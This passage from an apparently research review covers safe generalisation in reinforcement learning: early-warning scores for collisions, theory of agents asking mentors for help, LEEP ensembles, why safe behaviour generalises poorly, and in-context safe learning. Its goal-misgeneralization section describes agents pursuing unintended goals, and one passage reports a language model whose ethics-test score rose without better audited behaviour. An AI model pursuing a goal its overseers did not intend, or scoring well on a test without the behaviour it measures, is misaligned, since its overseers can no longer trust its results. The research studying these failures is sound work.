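The improvement on the medium setting disappeared in September, and one appeared on the hard setting instead. On the medium setting, September's agents without CLIP did as well as June's agents with it. Chance differences between training runs explain part of the change, since two sets of September runs with the same effective configuration differed by 7 to 8 percentage points. The reduction on the hard setting is larger than that and rests on ten runs per method, but some of it may come from timid driving. On that setting, agents trained with CLIP had no collisions and almost no reward in 28.6% of episodes, compared with 5.2% for agents trained without it.

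The June paper describes its test scenarios as held out from training, but they probably weren't. According to the paper, the simulator divides the scenario number by the size of the training pool and uses the remainder. With a pool of 10,000, the supposedly new scenarios 10,000 to 10,019 become scenarios 0 to 19, which the agent could have seen in training. The September paper acknowledges that its own test scenarios were not held out.

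Tetteh and Fleming also tested the early warning directly on a simulated racetrack, checking whether CLIP's scores were higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. All 96 AUC values fell between 0.149 and 0.497, below chance, while counting the steps since the start reached 0.512 to 0.614. Reversing the scores would lift the AUC values above chance but would not make the scores a useful warning. The danger score had almost the same correlation with collisions ten steps in the past as with collisions twenty steps ahead, so it carried next to no information about when a collision was coming.

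The danger score also did not work as intended during training. The program averaged it over thousands of steps before adjusting the collision penalty, which erased any information about timing, and the adjustment was negligible. The September analysis rules out this adjustment as the cause of the safer driving on the hard setting. The analysis did not measure early warning in MetaDrive itself.

### When asking provably works

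Theoretical work instead examines what an agent would need to stay safe while rarely asking for help. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) consider an agent that can consult a mentor at any step and must survive every step. Its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances at each step, so small risks add up. With a 99.9% chance of surviving each step, it has about a one in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 steps.

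They first prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and the safe action in one region can be unrelated to the safe action in any other. An agent that asks less and less often never gets an answer for most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but over enough steps catastrophe becomes almost certain, even though the mentor could have avoided it entirely.

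Two conditions rule out such worlds. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known class of policies simple enough to learn, and advice must carry over between similar situations. To state the latter condition, called local generalization, let $p(s,a)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after action $a$ in state $s$, and $m(s)$ the mentor's action there. Then for some constant $L$,

$$\left|\,p(s,m(s))-p(s,m(s'))\,\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert .$$

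Using the mentor's advice for state $s'$ in state $s$ changes the risk by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two states. Under these conditions, the agent can follow a policy learned from the mentor's answers and ask for help whenever the mentor has not recommended its intended action in a sufficiently similar state. It also asks at random from time to time to improve the policy. As the number of steps grows, both its extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking approach zero.

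*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn reward when some mistakes are permanent and the environment is never reset. Such an agent can come close to the mentor's average reward while asking for help less and less often.

The rule avoids warnings that come when the agent is already in mid-air, because it does not depend on predicting a catastrophe. At the edge of a pit, the agent asks for help before jumping if the mentor has never recommended that jump in a similar place. But the agent must measure similarity perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. In the CoinRun experiment with moved coins, the best available detector triggered requests for help that had no detectable connection with the coin appearing in the wrong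 place.

They also state that their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and the rate at which it stops asking is one reason. Over $T$ steps, the bound on the number of questions grows as

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}},$$

where $n$ is the number of features that describe a state. Ignoring constant factors, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature, 534,000 with ten and 934,000 with a hundred. An initial set of examples from the mentor could reduce these numbers, and so could a compact description of the state, provided that states close together in it really do call for the same precautions. A CoinRun image consists of 12,288 numbers, and for an agent that compared raw images the bound would allow a question at practically every step.

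## Why does safe behaviour carry over so poorly, and what has helped since?

Kenton and colleagues showed that agents still die in new layouts, but they offered little explanation beyond the delayed dangers of CoinRun. Later work suggests two explanations, one based on what a few training environments leave unknown and the other on the complexity of safe behaviour. Each accounts for part of the 2019 results.

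### A task that only looks fully visible

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. The robot can look through the enclosure windows, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so an agent that maximizes its training reward will rely on the maps. In a new zoo it may misread the map. If it reads, say, 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better to look through the windows, but nothing in training rewarded it for doing so.

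The task counts as fully observed because the map contains all the necessary information, but a robot that can't reliably interpret new maps is in much the same position as one without a map. Ghosh and colleagues formalize this with a probability distribution over all the Markov decision processes $\mathcal{M}$ that are consistent with the training data $\mathcal{D}$. Each episode begins by drawing one of these processes, and the agent must act without knowing which one it is in. A decision process with a hidden part is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This one is called the "epistemic POMDP" because the hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge.

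Their central result concerns a policy's expected total reward, $J(\pi)$:

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid\mathcal{D}\right].$$

The left side is the policy's return in the epistemic POMDP, and the right side is its expected return at test time. The two are equal if the real world is drawn from the agent's prior distribution $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M})$. The best policy for new environments is therefore the best one in this POMDP, and it can include actions that are second-best in every possible world. For example, looking through the windows is second-best whichever way of reading the maps is correct, because a robot that knew the correct way would do better with the map.

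In general the best policy also needs a memory. Ghosh and colleagues trained a DQN to label pictures, letting it guess as many times as it needed but taking away one point for each wrong guess. When it mislabelled a new picture, it repeated the same wrong label at every step, because the picture had not changed. An agent that instead tried labels in order of likelihood performed equally well in training and did better on new pictures.

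The DQN on the lava board has the same weakness. If it walks into a wall on a fully visible board, the image stays the same, so it repeats the move until time runs out. This explains timeouts well but deaths less well, because the first step onto lava ends the episode. The agent cannot learn from that mistake, so it would have to estimate its uncertainty before moving.

Averaging nine Q-networks is a rough way to account for such doubt. If each network stands for one possible world, the mean estimates what a move is worth across all of them. This estimate is optimistic because each network's value assumes that the agent will act from then on as if that network were right, in effect removing the uncertainty after one step. That may do little harm on the lava board, where the agent can turn away until the last moment. In CoinRun, the ensemble averaged preferences among actions, and the theory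 gives no reason to expect this to maximize reward.

The theory also fits the finding that disagreement was most useful as a warning after training on only ten levels, when many possible environments would still be consistent with what the agent had seen. But even an agent that solved the epistemic POMDP perfectly would sometimes die, because the lava game's rewards can favour taking a risk.

### Four policies trained together

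Ghosh and colleagues turned the theory into a method called LEEP, which trains four policies with PPO. Each policy gets its own random resample of the training levels, as a stand-in for one possible world. The method then combines them by taking the highest probability that any policy gives to each action and rescaling:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}.$$

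Training penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy, because a lower bound on the combined policy's return falls as the individual policies move away from it. Policies that each do well alone can therefore do badly when combined. This may explain the disappointing results of the CoinRun ensemble, whose five agents trained independently, with nothing to keep their policies compatible.

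Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a suite of generated video games that includes a version of CoinRun, with 200 training levels per game. On new levels, LEEP clearly outscored ordinary PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish. When they cut the Maze training set to 50 levels, PPO's score on new levels fell during training to below that of its initial random policy. LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty scored between PPO and LEEP on Maze, so simple ensembling can help in a video game, even though it brought no significant improvement in CoinRun.

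LEEP's rule for combining policies may work better for earning reward than for staying safe. The rule keeps any action that even one policy favours. Ghosh and colleagues intended this, because a good action under uncertainty can look poor in most of the possible worlds. A wrong turn in a maze only wastes time, but at the edge of a lava pit, the action that only one policy favours may be a fatal jump.

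Suppose an agent must choose between jumping and waiting, and three policies give the jump a probability of 0.01 while the fourth gives it 0.9. The agent would jump 48% of the time under LEEP's rule, 23% under an ordinary average, and about 5% under the averaged logits of the 2019 CoinRun experiment. The penalty should make such disagreements rarer. Still, Ghosh and colleagues reported only returns, so their results don't show whether LEEP causes more or fewer catastrophes than PPO.

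### Is safe behaviour harder to learn?

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that the difficulty lies in safety itself, because the right way to do a task safely depends on the task in a more complicated way than the right way to simply do it.

If a drone flying to a target can ignore obstacles, moving the target slightly changes the best route slightly. If a forbidden zone lies in between, the same small move can switch the best route from one side of the zone to the other. A student that has learned the route to one target can then be badly wrong about the route to a nearby one.

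The Lipschitz constant measures this steepness. For a mapping $K$ from a task $Q$ to the best controller for that task, it is

$$\text{Lip}(K)=\sup_{Q_1\neq Q_2}\frac{\lVert K(Q_1)-K(Q_2)\rVert}{\lVert Q_1-Q_2\rVert},$$

the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task. A student that copies the answer from the nearest familiar task needs examples twice as close together when the constant doubles. If tasks vary along three dimensions, that means about eight times as many examples.

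Slutzky and colleagues analyse a linear system, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state, the control signal and outside disturbances. The task specifies which deviations are costly, and a safe controller has to perform as well as possible under the worst disturbances. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

$$\text{Lip}(K_{\text{safe}})\ \ge\ \frac{\alpha^3}{\lVert A\rVert\left(2+4\lVert B\rVert^2\lVert R^{-1}\rVert\right)}\;\text{Lip}(K_{\text{unsafe}}).$$

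Here $A$ describes how the current state carries over to the next, $B$ the effect of the controls and $R$ the penalty on using them, while $\alpha$, which is at most 1, measures how well the three line up. If $\alpha$, $\lVert B\rVert$ and $\lVert R^{-1}\rVert$ are all 1, the factor is $1/(6\lVert A\rVert)$. It is about 17 when $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.01 but only 0.64 when $\lVert A\rVert$ is 0.26, which is close to the largest $\lVert A\rVert$ the theorem allows in this case. The proof therefore guarantees a steeper safe mapping only for systems that settle down quickly on their own. In simulations with randomly drawn systems, however, the safe mapping was consistently steeper, even when the theorem's conditions did not hold.

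The experiments compare students that imitate a safe teacher with students that imitate a teacher that ignores safety. In one, a neural network learns to fly a simulated quadcopter to a given position. One safe teacher avoids forbidden cubes, and another accounts for a force that pushes the quadcopter in the worst direction. In another, a small language model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, learns from GPT-5.2 to handle customer records in a simulated browser. The safe teacher there follows rules such as warning the user about an invalid email address. The errors below measure how far the student's output is from the teacher's.

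| Experiment | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| Linear system, limited data | Unsafe | 1.4 | 34 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, avoids forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 145 |
| Quadcopter | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194 |
| Quadcopter | Unsafe | 0.33 | 25 |
| Language model | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Language model | Unsafe | 15.8 | 16.9 |

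The quadcopter students copied all three teachers well on familiar targets, but on new targets the error was six to eight times as large with a safe teacher as with the unsafe one. The gap is smaller but still clear for the language model, whose error rose by 9.5 points with the safe teacher and by 1.2 with the unsafe one. These errors are not accident rates, because a student can differ a lot from its teacher without entering a forbidden cube, or enter one after a tiny deviation.

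Slutzky and colleagues cite the 2019 study as evidence that safety often fails to carry over even when the ability to do the task does. The study supports this only loosely, because the agents on the lava board also failed to reach the goal in some new layouts. In the simplified CoinRun, lava was the only obstacle left, so getting across it safely was most of the task. The methods also differ, since Slutzky and colleagues study only imitation and the 2019 agents learned from their own rewards. The theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden areas such as lava.

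Their idea still suits the lava board well, because nearly all the variation in the correct values of moves comes from the lava. Without it, nearly all moves would have the same correct value, and shifting it by one cell can make a good move fatal.

But how complicated safe behaviour is for a network to learn depends on its input. To avoid the lava, an agent only has to know whether the next cell contains it. In an image centred on the agent, that cell would always appear in the same place, and one simple rule would cover every board. The DQN received the whole board in fixed coordinates, so it had to learn the rule for each position. Slutzky and colleagues suggest looking for representations that simplify the link between a task and its safe execution. On the lava board, at least, the difficulty may come as much from how the board is encoded as from safety itself.

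### Competent agents with the wrong goal

Both explanations can hold even if the agent has learned the right goal. Pursuing the wrong goal is a separate problem called goal misgeneralization, as when CoinRun agents ignore a coin that has been moved. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* and contrasted it with capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

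*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which Kenton co-wrote, extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. In one of the paper's gridworlds, an agent collects apples and can pick up shields to protect itself from monsters that chase it. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always around, kept collecting shields in longer episodes after the monsters were gone.

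Both papers mainly study test environments that differ systematically from the training environments, whereas the 2019 layouts all came from one distribution, and the agents that died showed no sign of seeking out lava. With additional random lava boards, an agent would eventually see every combination it might meet, but with a million more CoinRun levels that had the coin at the far right, it would never learn to look for the coin elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their agents by placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels.

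An alarm based on value estimates, like the one Kenton and colleagues built, may miss mistakes in an agent's actions, because a PPO agent's value estimates and actions can be wrong in different ways. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable, the agent's value estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

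More recently, in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goals agents will pursue in unfamiliar mazes. Their agents learned to seek objects of a certain colour and shape. Shape generally influenced the agents' later choices more than colour did, and preferences from a first stage of training often persisted after a second stage with a different goal.

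### Planning with disagreement

Adding training cases does not always solve the problem either. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that training a language model on cases resembling those in a test of ethical dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its behaviour in separate audits.

Two of the four researchers behind the lava experiment, Angelos Filos and Yarin Gal, took the ensemble in another direction. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models on recordings of expert driving. Each model scores a whole planned route by how likely an expert would be to drive it. The car then follows either the plan with the best average score or the plan whose lowest score is best:

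$$y^*=\arg\max_y\,\min_k\,\log q_k(y\mid x),$$

where $x$ is the scene, $y$ a plan and $q_k$ the $k$-th model. Under this worst-case rule, one model that considers a plan very unlikely can sink it, the opposite of LEEP's preference for any action that one policy likes. Because the models judge complete plans, the car also avoids mixing the beginning of one plan with the end of another, a suspected problem in CoinRun.

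The cars trained in one simulated town and then drove in conditions not found there. A drive counted as successful if the car reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

| New condition | Single model | Best average score | Best worst-case score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unusual turns | 74% | 84% | 87% |
| Hills | 70% | 98% | 88% |
| Roundabouts | 20% | 38% | 42% |

Even the better rule failed at more than half of the roundabouts. The safety gains were also less consistent than the success rates. On unusual turns, the averaging rule had more infractions per kilometre than the single model, although the difference was well within the margin of error. The models' disagreement was a more useful warning signal than in CoinRun, since it helped to predict crashes four seconds ahead. A variant of the method hands control to an expert when disagreement is high and learns from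 what the expert does. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations, but it could forget earlier skills.

Filos and colleagues write that the 2019 study used ensembles to detect and avoid catastrophic actions, but that its method could not recover from or adapt to a change in distribution. This describes the method accurately, though the 2019 experiments never included such a change. They also cite the study as an example of optimizing a combination of mean and variance, but the 2019 study used such a combination only as an alarm.

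### Learning after deployment

In the workshop version of *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton and colleagues proposed letting agents learn in the test environment, starting from a safe prior acquired in training. In *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Moeini, Kwon and colleagues developed SCARED, a method of this general kind. The agent's network weights stay fixed after training, but it receives a record of everything it has done in the new environment, including in earlier episodes. This record gives it the memory that Ghosh and colleagues found a good policy generally needs.

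Every action can bring a cost as well as a reward, and the user sets a budget $\delta$ for the total cost of an episode. Training aims to solve

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K}G(\tau_k)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\left[G_c(\tau_k)\right]\le\delta\ \text{ for every } k,$$

where $G(\tau_k)$ is the reward collected in episode $k$ and $G_c(\tau_k)$ the cost. The method penalizes only episodes that exceed the budget, so the agent gains nothing from being more cautious than the user asked.

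In one experiment, the agent moved through a nine-by-nine grid with hidden obstacles (25, for example) and perceived only its own position. The obstacles and goals were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges during testing. Over successive episodes, SCARED collected more reward and incurred lower safety penalties, and it did the same in simulated robot tasks. Nearly all episodes stayed within the budget for these penalties, and a larger budget led to bolder behaviour and higher rewards. Competing methods that updated their weights in the new environment did not learn to behave safely.

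The agent finds a hidden obstacle by stepping on it. The grid tests allowed between one and ten such steps per episode, but an agent on the lava board has a single episode and dies on the first such step. The budget limits only the average cost, so it is a weak safeguard when even one accident is unacceptable. Moeini and colleagues caution that the method needs a reliable cost signal, does not remove the risk from hazards that nobody modelled, and should operate alongside human oversight.
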